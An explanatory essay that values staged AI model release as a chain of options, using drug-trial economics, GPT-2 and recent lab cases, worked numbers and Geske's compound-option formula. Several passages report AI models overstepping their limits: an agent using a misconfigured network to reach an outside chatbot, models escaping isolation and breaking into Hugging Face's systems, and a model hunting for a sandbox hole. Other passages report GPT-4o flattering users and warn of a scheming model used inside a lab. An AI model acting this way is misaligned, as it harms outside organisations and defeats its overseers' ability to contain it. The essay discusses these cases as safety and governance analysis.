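# Staged release of AI models as a chain of options: applying the economics of drug development

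## What staged release, drug trials and options have in common

Staged release means giving access to an AI model in steps, each wider than the last, with a decision before each step. It usually starts with internal deployment, when only the developer's staff and systems use the model. Selected outsiders, such as safety testers and business partners, get access next. At general release, anyone may use it. A gate is the decision point between two stages, where the release continues, pauses or stops.

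Drug companies develop medicines in much the same way, and economists have a well-developed method for valuing that work. A company that pays for a small trial of a new drug buys the right, but not the obligation, to run a large trial if the small one goes well. In finance, such a right is called an option. If each step of a model release is also an option on the next step, the same method can help a lab decide whether another month of testing is worthwhile.

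### The phases of drug development

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may test a new drug in people and, later, whether it may sell the drug. Preclinical research, in the laboratory and in animals, comes first. The FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for patients, says researchers must find out whether the drug could cause serious harm. The studies are usually small, but they must provide detailed information on doses and toxicity. The company then applies to begin trials in people, and the agency has 30 days to let them start or, in rare cases, impose a hold.

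The trials themselves run in phases. The rounded figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, the part of the guide on clinical research.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What it asks | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How much of the drug can the body tolerate, and what are the acute side effects? | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs that it works, and what else does it do? | About 33% |
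| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit a specific group, and does it cause rarer or slower harms? | 25 to 30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | After approval | Is it safe in ordinary use? | Not applicable |

Between phases 3 and 4, FDA reviewers examine all the data the company has submitted and decide whether to approve the drug. The agency continues to monitor the drug after it reaches the market, according to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*.

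This order keeps both spending and the number of people at risk low while little is known. The later, larger trials are also needed to detect rare side effects. A side effect that strikes one person in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of appearing among 80 volunteers, and about a 95% chance among 3,000. Greater care in phase 1 cannot make up for the small number of volunteers, and a few dozen testers can miss a rare failure of an AI model for the same reason.

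Drug companies call the decision at the end of each phase "go/no-go", but they have more than two choices. WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals*, a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also lists delaying, shrinking, expanding, selling or redirecting a programme. In one of its examples, a kidney cancer drug does well in phase 2, and the company takes it to phase 3 while starting another phase 2 trial in lung cancer. An AI lab has a similar range of choices at each stage of a release. For example, it can limit a model to its partners for longer or release it with some functions switched off.

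The amount of evidence required to pass a gate is a policy choice that can change. In its patient guide, the FDA still asks for adequate data from two large controlled trials. But in February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one such trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. The confirmatory evidence can come from animal models, related drugs or real-world use. Former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the change, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

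### What waiting is worth

The standard test of an investment is its net present value. The firm adds up what the project will bring in, marks down later sums because money in hand can earn interest, and subtracts the cost. The textbook rule is to invest whenever the result is positive. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this rule is wrong when the firm could wait and the investment is irreversible, meaning the firm cannot get its money back. A steel plant, for example, can only make steel, so if demand for steel collapses, nobody will pay much for the plant.

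An opportunity to invest resembles a call option on a share. The holder of a call option may exercise it by buying the share at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price, and will do so only if the share turns out to be worth more than that. For a firm, exercising the option means investing in the project, and the exercise price is the project's cost. Investing also ends the option, because the firm can no longer decide not to invest.

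Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal chance. The average is 120, so investing now has a net present value of 20, and the textbook rule is to go ahead. Suppose instead that the firm can wait a year, by which time it will know the project's value. In the good case it invests 100 for a net gain of 80, and in the bad case it does nothing. The average gain is 40, which at 10% interest is worth 36.4 today. Waiting is therefore worth 16.4 more than investing now.

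All of that gain comes from avoiding the bad case, since a firm that invests today has a 50% chance of losing 40. Irreversibility matters because a firm that could return the project for its full 100 after bad news could invest at once and risk only a year's interest.

Waiting is worthwhile only if something useful changes during the wait. If the firm knows no more after a year than it does now, it faces the same gamble a year later, worth 18.2 instead of 20. The OECD, the economic organisation of mostly rich countries, likewise says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that uncertainty and irreversibility justify a different decision rule only if there is also a chance to learn more. For an AI model, the useful change could be a test result or a better defence, such as repairs to software that the model would otherwise help people attack.

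The value of waiting, 36.4, also assumes that the opportunity will still exist in a year. If it might be lost, for example because a rival takes the market, that value falls in proportion to the chance of loss. At a 45% chance, waiting is worth 20, the same as investing now.

### From land to factories to sequences

The argument started in environmental economics, with Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the model in its barest form. A planner must choose, in each of two periods, whether to preserve or develop a piece of land. Development is permanent. Nobody knows the later benefits of either choice until the second period begins. A planner who plugs in the average benefit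 and decides at once will develop too readily, a mistake that Fisher attributed to generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included. The size of the mistake is

value of waiting = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E stands for the average over possible futures. The first term is the result of looking and then picking the better course. The second is the result of picking whichever course is better on average, without looking. The first can never be smaller than the second. In the example above, leaving interest aside, the terms are 40 and 20. Nothing in the formula requires the planner to be timid: someone who cares only about average results should still be willing to pay for the chance to look first.

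Pindyck's example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50. Building now is worth $300, and waiting is worth $386. A firm that builds today gives up the option to wait, and Pindyck counted that $386 as a cost. The factory's full cost is therefore $1,186, more than the $1,100 it will earn. If the factory cost less than $642, building at once would be better, because a year's lost revenue would outweigh the protection against a bad price. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) developed this reasoning into a general theory of investment by firms.

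In a 1997 paper, Fisher proved that the environmental and business versions are formally the same. The right to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting are valuable only together, because the decision maker has to learn something and still be able to act on it.

One assumption in Arrow and Fisher's original model fits drugs and AI badly. As Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*, their model had information arriving with the passage of time, whatever the planner did with the land. A drug company cannot learn the result of a phase 2 trial by waiting. It has to pay for the trial and give the drug to patients, and in return it gets knowledge and the right to start phase 3. Economists call this a compound option, an option whose exercise yields another option. A model release involves both kinds of learning. A lab can wait for outside research and better defences,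 but some facts about a model emerge only when people use it. A limited release reveals some of those facts while limiting exposure.

### The release of GPT-2

The best-known early staged release of a language model took nine months of 2019. In February the San Francisco lab OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size. OpenAI withheld it and published a version with 124 million. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, including for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also knew that other researchers could build the same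 thing, so it could hope only to gain time by withholding the model.

In May OpenAI adopted the term "staged release". It published the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and shared the two larger versions with selected partners. It released the 774-million version publicly in August and the full model in November. OpenAI staged the public release by model size, whereas the term now usually means gradually widening access to a single model. But access to the full GPT-2 also widened in stages, from staff to partners to the public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines the practice as release in stages with time between them for monitoring and for research on harms, which covers both approaches.

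OpenAI kept the right to stop at each gate. In August it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. However, it never published a pass mark. The May update listed factors it had weighed, including ease of use, the likelihood that others would replicate the model, signs of misuse and demand for good uses, but did not say what level of any of them would have halted the release.

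The wait produced information. In August, OpenAI reported work by Cornell researchers in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had scored the versions for credibility on a ten-point scale, with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. The two reactions are consistent because the final decision depended on how much harm the full model would add to what was already public.

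Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August the lab had said a working system would probably need to catch at least 99.9%. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also concluded that the field needed standards for studying bias in language models.

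Meanwhile, the benefit of holding back was shrinking. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Nobody had yet released a model as large as the full GPT-2, partly because several other developers had also chosen to stage their releases. Larger models were public by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give others a complete test case. Researchers never agreed on whether the exercise had been worthwhile. MIT Technology Review reported in August that some saw it as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

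In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It first offered the model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights (the file of parameters that lets anyone run a model) later. The weights leaked after 12 days, so the company lost the choice over their release that the first stage was meant to preserve.

### Formal models of AI release

OpenAI's 2019 posts describe a chain of options without putting a value on any of them. Economists first studied the related problem of adopting a technology while society is still learning about its harms. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI when the productivity of safety research is unknown, cites work on that problem by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) and Gans (2025). Formal option and timing models of AI release itself mostly date from late 2025 onward.

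In November 2025, Buhai's *Real Option AI* modelled a firm that can make cheap, reversible "patches" or costly "pivots" that are harder to undo, and that also controls how often it publishes news of its performance and safety. The firm waits, patches, waits again and then pivots, going publicly quiet just before a big change. Because the theory concerns a firm's reputation and profits, it explains more about the timing of releases than about danger to the public. A month later, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) addressed danger with a model in which labs race to deploy a very powerful system, and safety improves with research time, but by less and less. The paper uses a random process from option theory to represent technological uncertainty, but its results come from comparing the payoffs of the lab that moves first and the lab that follows.

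Two papers from July 2026 deal directly with the order in which people get access. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares public release with a first stage reserved for defenders, which leaves attackers one model generation behind. Some of its inputs are estimates from a panel of language models, so its figures are better read as illustrations than as measurements. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines how much such a head start is worth when attackers can turn to a substitute and some defenders are slow to deploy fixes or never get access.

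## Dividing a release into stages and marking what can be undone

Those papers take the order of access as given, but a lab planning a release has to define the stages itself. Counting users is a poor way to do this, because an important change in access may add few users. Moving a model from a sealed test environment into the staff's everyday software, for example, lets it reach the internet. Another example is a company publishing the weights of a model it has long sold as a service, after which it can never switch the model off again.

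For each possible stage, the lab should write down who has access, what harm is possible, what the lab can learn, and what it would cost to go back. It should put a gate wherever the harm, the learning or the cost of reversal changes sharply.

| Stage | Who has access | Harm that becomes possible | What the lab can learn | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers and automated training jobs, in sealed environments | The model escapes and reaches outside systems | What the model can do, and how it behaves under test | Lost computing time and a delayed project |
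| Internal deployment | Staff, through their ordinary tools | Leaked data, damage to the lab's own code and systems | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | Staff return to an older model and check the work of the new one |
| Selected partners | Vetted companies and testers | Misuse by a partner or by someone who steals its access | Failures in unfamiliar settings | Notice to a short list of known users |
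| General release | Anyone, through the lab's service | Deliberate misuse at scale | Rare failures and attackers' methods | Disruption for every user |
| Published weights | Anyone, on their own machines | The same misuse, with nobody watching | Outside research, but little about ordinary use | No way back |

Each step up to general release teaches the lab more and is harder to reverse. Publishing the weights is irreversible, and it also weakens the safeguards and leaves the developer unable to see how people use the model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers five kinds of safeguard: filtering the training data, later training to shape the model's behaviour, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. Monitoring and access control work only while the developer runs the model, and anyone who has the weights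 can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests because, he said, weights can't be pulled back after release.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI combines four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. How much OpenAI relies on each layer changes from stage to stage.

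During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its job from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. If monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

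Those 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay. On 20 September an agent in training found a misconfigured part of the network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. A lab that wants to reverse quickly also needs a limit on how long people may take to decide.

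Internal deployment takes the model out of isolation. Staff use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, testers look for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replay records of past Codex work to see how the new model tends to behave. The company installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. It also monitors everything its frontier models do at this stage, mainly for attempts to send data out, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

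External deployment adds users who are trying to do harm. OpenAI runs more tests, publishes the results in a "system card" and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews alerts from internal use, which provide evidence for the decision to release the model externally. After release, software agents and human reviewers look for misuse that spans several accounts.

OpenAI offers stronger capabilities only to vetted users through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. It counts these programmes among its safeguards for external deployment and does not treat access for selected partners as a separate stage. Some capabilities may therefore never be released beyond those partners.

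Where the first gate falls depends on the model's capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI gave a model the Critical rating for the first time in *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, because Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback), which would put gates inside the research stage.

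OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, covers less of the early stages. It applies to models that the company has deployed externally, and to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might circumvent oversight. Under the framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This practice is worth copying, because a lab could use the list of conditions to decide in advance what would make it reverse a release.

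### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has staged access by offering two models at once. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company made Claude Fable 5 available to all users and limited Claude Mythos 5 to partners in Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Anthropic presented Fable as the safer version of Mythos. This arrangement gives the public most of the benefit straight away, and the lab can decide later whether to release the riskier version more widely. Its weakness is that if the public version turns out to have a flaw, people will suspect the restricted one as well.

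Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro widely in November 2025 but held back its slower, stronger "Deep Think" mode for extra safety testing, then offered it to subscribers on its top plan a few weeks later. Google also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but serves its main Gemini models only through its own products and cloud. It sometimes announces a model well before opening access. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, complained that Google had presented Gemini 4 Carbon when nobody outside the company could use it. Such an announcement is not a stage in the sense used here, because it gives no users access to the model and so produces no evidence from use, though it does show rivals how far the company has got.

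### How reversal changes the value of waiting

Suppose a month of testing would reveal whether a model has a serious flaw. Call the chance of a flaw p. If the model is sound, releasing it now brings a month of extra benefit, b. If it is flawed and the lab has already released it, the lab will find out after that month and withdraw it. By then the model has done harm h, and the withdrawal itself costs c. Leaving interest aside,

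gain from waiting = p × (h + c) − (1 − p) × b

The lab should wait a month for the test result if the loss it expects to avoid is larger than the benefit it expects to give up. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of a flaw and would bring a benefit of 5 a month without one. If the lab runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw a flawed release after a month, and we can put the total loss from harm and withdrawal at 10. Waiting then avoids an average loss of 1 but gives up an average benefit of 4.5, so the lab should release now. If the lab publishes the weights instead, it cannot end the harm after a month, and the total loss might be 100. Waiting then avoids an average loss of 10 and gives up the same 4.5, so the lab should test first. With these numbers, waiting becomes the better choice once the loss from a flawed release exceeds 45.

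The harm h is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the number of days the lab takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and shut the model off. Better monitoring and a faster off switch both shorten that time, so both lower the value of waiting. But an off switch does little against a harm nobody can see, and nothing against one that happens all at once, such as the theft of a database.

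The formula also assumes that a month of testing would find the flaw. If only real use can reveal it, the lab should look for the smallest reversible stage that would do so.

### What three episodes cost, and what they undid

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said its routine tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

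That reversal caused users very little inconvenience, because the old version still existed and most people preferred it. It ended the exposure after about four days but could not withdraw advice that people had already followed. The worst effects of such advice would fall on users rather than OpenAI, so a rollback can be easy for the lab and still leave most of the damage in place.

Anthropic's reversal in June 2026 was far more disruptive. On 12 June, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government sent the company an export control directive that suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the letter did not detail the security concern. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive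 did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

How much the company lost by reversing the release thus depended on how well it could tell its users apart. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, concluded that companies must now consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. The same applies to other divisions, such as business and private users, or vetted and unvetted ones. A lab that wants the option of withdrawing a model from one group must be able to identify that group before releasing the model.

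Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Fable 5, the supposedly safer model, was still offline. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which the directive did not cover, and they had had only a few days to build on the new ones. If the order had come a year later, it would have broken far more products. A lab should therefore run its most thorough checks soon after opening a gate, while reversing the release would still disrupt few products.

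It is much harder to say what the shutdown achieved, because attacks that did not happen are difficult to count. According to the statement in techyes' *Anthropic fable mythos ban ai shutdown* (2026), Anthropic understood the government's worry to be a "narrow potential jailbreak", a way around the model's refusals, and objected to a recall on that ground. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis. The order could only prevent later attacks, since anyone who had already used the model to find a software flaw kept that knowledge.

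At the administration's request, OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. On 26 June, in the same month as a new executive order on government vetting, it released the model to only about 20 customers whom the administration had approved, and it expected to widen access within weeks. OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools. Everyone else had to wait, but nobody lost a model they were already using, as they would in a recall. The drawback of limiting access this way is that the lab learns only from the few customers who have the model.

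### Patches and pivots

In Buhai's model of patches and pivots, the firm tracks z, its private technical and reputational position, which drifts over time with random shocks. If z falls to a lower trigger β₁, the firm pays K₁ for a patch, and z jumps to a target z₁\*. If z rises to an upper trigger β₂, the firm pays a larger cost K₂ for a pivot, and z jumps to a target z₂\*. The firm waits while z is between the triggers. Buyers see only noisy reports of z and adopt the product once their estimate of z passes a cutoff.

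If V(z) is the value of the firm at position z, the triggers satisfy

V(β₁) = V(z₁\*) − K₁ and V(β₂) = V(z₂\*) − K₂

At each trigger, leaving things as they are is worth exactly as much as paying for the move, while between triggers waiting is worth more. The value of waiting therefore also applies to a product that the firm keeps changing.

The version of the model that Buhai solves does not explain why firms patch at the bottom trigger and pivot at the top one. In that version, the cost of a move does not depend on where the firm starts, so the best available move must be worth the same at both triggers. V(z₁\*) − K₁ therefore equals V(z₂\*) − K₂, and the firm is indifferent between a patch and a pivot at either trigger. Explaining the pattern would require a further assumption, such as a cost that varies with the starting point.

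Reversibility matters most in the part of the model about debt. A firm with lenders may time its moves badly, but Buhai shows that the resulting loss of value is at most the cost to a new owner of forcing through the least reversible move. Debt does not change the timing of patches that a new owner could easily reverse.

Buhai's model leaves out much that matters in planning a staged release. The firm in the model already knows its own position, so it has nothing to learn from a limited release. Nobody outside the firm and its buyers can be harmed. The firm can also move again after any patch or pivot, so no step is as final as publishing weights. The GPT-4o update shows what can go wrong if a lab uses the model's categories without accounting for these omissions. In engineering terms the update was a patch, cheap to make and quick to reverse, but it reached a very large number of people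 within days. A lab that required a gate review only for pivots would have released it without one. How strict the review is should depend on how many people a change affects and how badly, regardless of what the change costs to make.

### How far models resemble drugs

During a staged release, developers retrain a model, adjust its instructions and connect it to new tools, and each change makes some of the earlier evidence less reliable. By contrast, a drug stays the same molecule from the first trial to the pharmacy, so evidence from phase 1 still applies in phase 3. Even a model with fixed weights can become more capable as users learn to get more out of it, which is why OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound. A release plan therefore needs a rule about which changes send a model back through a gate. A lab can also repair a model that fails and try again, whereas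 a company can change the dose of a toxic drug but not the molecule.

Early drug research endangers few people outside the laboratory or the trial, but early AI research can endanger outsiders before anyone has approved the model for use. During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, with safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models got past their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI also reported that in another internal evaluation a model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post its results on a public website. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’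 Cyber Threshold*.

Internal use may also pose dangers that emerge more slowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a lab could unknowingly use a scheming model, one that hides its real aims, for the research that produces the next models.

The first gate therefore has to come before internal deployment and, for the most capable models, before parts of training. An option analysis of the early stages has to count possible harm to outsiders as well as the lab's own spending.

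Evidence of a model's safety goes out of date faster because people attack the model. Some diseases evolve resistance to drugs, but attackers deliberately study a model's test results to find weaknesses, and they share what they find. A model that withstood every known jailbreak on the day of its release may fail a month later without having changed. After release, an AI lab therefore has to watch for new attacks as well as for the rare failures that drug regulators look for.

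Drug trials and AI release gates also test for different failures. Drugs that fail in phase 2 or phase 3 most often do so because they do not work well enough. AI release gates mainly test for danger, and a dangerous model may work extremely well. A company that drops an ineffective drug gives up a product that few doctors would have prescribed, so stopping is usually in its own interest. A lab that stops a dangerous model may give up its best product, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. The rate at which drugs fail for lack of effect is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often a model should fail a safety gate or how willing a lab will be to stop one.

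## Calculating the value of the whole sequence

The formula for waiting a month covers only one decision. When a release has several gates, how much a lab should pay to reach the first depends on what it will do at the second, so analysts work backward. They first calculate what general release is worth to a lab that has seen every test result, then value each earlier gate in turn.

### Working backwards from the last gate

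On reaching a stage, the lab can stop, which brings nothing further, or pay for the stage in the hope of passing the next gate. The value of having reached stage k is the better of those two choices:

Vₖ = max{0, Bₖ − Cₖ + dₖ × pₖ × Vₖ₊₁}

Cₖ is the cost of the stage, and Bₖ is the benefit the stage itself brings, less any harm. The chance of passing the gate at the end of the stage is pₖ. The discount factor dₖ, usually a little below 1, accounts for the time the stage takes. Vₖ₊₁ is the value of reaching the next stage. It must be calculated for a model that has passed the gate, because such a model is less likely to be dangerous than an untested one. The formula leaves out money already spent, because stopping would not recover it.

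Aryal, Ciliberto and colleagues (2022) apply almost the same recursion to drugs in *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations*. They leave out Bₖ, since a drug earns nothing before approval. They use the jump in share prices on news of an approval to estimate that an approved drug from a small firm is worth $2.16 billion on average. Only 6.6% of small firms' candidates are approved, and approval takes years, so the expected profit is worth $88 million when the firm starts preclinical research. They separately use share-price reactions to announcements of new candidates to estimate that investors value a drug at that stage at $50 million. The difference, $38 million, is their estimate of the firm's expected development cost.

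### A running illustration with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, are not adjusted for interest, and include benefits and harms to everyone, inside and outside the lab.

Suppose a lab has a new model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. General release brings a benefit of 100, but if the model is dangerous, it also does 1,500 of harm. Gate one is a set of tests before outsiders get access. It costs 5, catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. Gate two comes at the end of a limited release to selected partners, which brings a benefit of 10 but does 30 of harm if the model is dangerous. Using what it learns from the limited release, the lab catches 80% of the remaining dangerous models and wrongly stops 5% of the remaining safe ones. The delay cuts the benefit of general release from 100 to 90.

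It helps to imagine 10,000 such models going through the gates.

| Point in the release | Safe models left | Dangerous models left | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before gate one | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| After gate one | 8,100 | 100 | 1.22% |
| After gate two | 7,695 | 20 | 0.26% |

The last decision is whether to give general release to a model that has passed both gates. Its chance of being dangerous is 20 in 7,715, so general release is worth 90 − 0.0026 × 1,500, or about 86.1, and the lab should go ahead. Gate two stops 80 dangerous models and 405 safe ones. A model in that group has a 16.5% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would be worth 90 − 247, or −157, so the lab should stop it.

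One step earlier, the model has passed gate one and has a 1.22% chance of being dangerous. The lab could go straight to general release, which is worth 100 − 0.0122 × 1,500, or 81.7. It could instead start with the limited release, which is worth 10 − 0.0122 × 30, or 9.6, on its own. The limited release also gives the lab a 94.1% chance of passing gate two and collecting 86.1, which adds 81.0. The total is 90.7, so the limited release is better.

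Half of the 1,800 models that gate one stops are dangerous. General release would be worth −650. Even a limited release would lose 5 on average, and passing gate two afterwards would not make such a model safe enough to release. The lab should therefore stop these models too.

Back at the start, the lab pays 5 for gate one and has an 82% chance of reaching a position worth 90.7. The whole sequence is therefore worth 0.82 × 90.7 − 5, or 69.3. Adding up the outcomes forwards gives the same answer:

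- **Release now:** 100 − 0.10 × 1,500 = −50
- **Gate one only:** 0.82 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,500 − 5 = 62
- **Both gates:** −5 + (0.82 × 10 − 0.01 × 30) + (0.7715 × 90 − 0.002 × 1,500) = 69.3

A lab that considered only immediate release would value it at −50 and shelve the model. Shelving is worth 0, so the two gates add 69.3, most of which comes from the first.

Gate two adds 7.3. The limited release adds 10, which only offsets the 10 lost to the delay. The gain comes from preventing 12 of expected harm, minus 4.4 of benefit lost from the models it stops and 0.3 of expected harm during the limited release. The gain would vanish if attackers could do 764 of harm during the limited release instead of 30.

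The illustration treats every stop as final. A lab that could repair a stopped model and test it again would have a more valuable sequence.

### Geske's formula for a value that keeps moving

In the illustration, the benefit of general release is a fixed number. In practice, demand, prices and rival products change it from month to month, and a lab may decide at a gate that the market is no longer worth entering. Robert Geske published a formula for this kind of problem in 1979. It values a call on a call: the right to pay once for the right to pay again and receive an asset. Kwok, in *Compound options*, writes it essentially as follows:

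value = S e^(−qT₂) N₂(a + σ√T₁, b + σ√T₂; ρ) − X₂ e^(−rT₂) N₂(a, b; ρ) − X₁ e^(−rT₁) N(a)

where

a = [ln(S/S\*) + (r − q − σ²/2)T₁] / (σ√T₁)

b = [ln(S/X₂) + (r − q − σ²/2)T₂] / (σ√T₂)

ρ = √(T₁/T₂)

| Symbol | Meaning in finance | Counterpart in a release |
|---|---|---|
| S | Today's price of the asset | Today's estimate of what general release will earn |
| X₁, T₁ | First payment and its date | Cost of the limited release, and when it starts |
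| X₂, T₂ | Second payment and its date | Cost of general release, and when it starts |
| S\* | Asset price at T₁ that makes the remaining option worth exactly X₁ | Lowest estimate at which the limited release is worth paying for |
| σ | Volatility, the yearly spread of the asset's returns | How much the estimate tends to move in a year |
| r | Risk-free interest rate | The same |
| q | Income the asset pays to its owner, which an option holder misses | Earnings lost by waiting |
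| N(a) | Chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a | Weight on making the first payment |
| N₂(a, b; ρ) | Chance that two such variables, with correlation ρ, fall below a and b | Weight on making both payments |

The first term is what the holder expects to receive, and the other two are the second payment and the first payment, in that order. The formula multiplies each payment by the chance that the holder will choose to make it. These chances apply in an artificial world where every asset grows at the risk-free rate, so they are not forecasts.

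Huang and Oosterlee (2026), in *An Analytic COS Method for Compound Option Valuation*, test their method against Geske's formula with S = 100, X₁ = 10 after one year, X₂ = 80 after two, an interest rate of 2% and volatility of 40%. Solving for S\* gives 74.0, so the holder makes the first payment only if the asset is worth more than 74.0 after one year. The weight on making the first payment is 73%, and the weight on making both is 52%. The option is therefore worth 71.94 − 39.88 − 7.12 = 24.94, which matches the value Huang and Oosterlee report. A contract that required both payments would be worth only 13.34, so the right to stop adds 11.60.

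Geske's formula handles two payments. *The Compound BSDE Method* (2026) gives a version for any number of payments, with one term for the asset and one for each payment, weighted by the chance that the holder has continued to that date. But each extra stage needs its own threshold like S\*, and finding it requires valuing all the later stages. *Compound Real Option Valuation with Phase-Specific Volatility* (Cassimon, Engelen and Yordanov, 2011) treats a software launch as a four-option chain of design, coding, testing and launch. It lets volatility differ between phases because managers learn about the market as they go. Assuming the same high volatility throughout would overvalue such a project.

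Geske's method gives the right price in finance because a trader could copy the option by holding some of the asset and borrowing money, and could profit from anyone who quoted a different price. Traders can't do this with an unreleased AI model because nobody can buy a small piece of it. Hauschild and Reimsbach (2014) acknowledge the same problem for drugs in *Modeling sequential R&D investments*. They suggest using a traded asset that moves closely with the project as a stand-in, and treating the result as an upper limit on the project's value.

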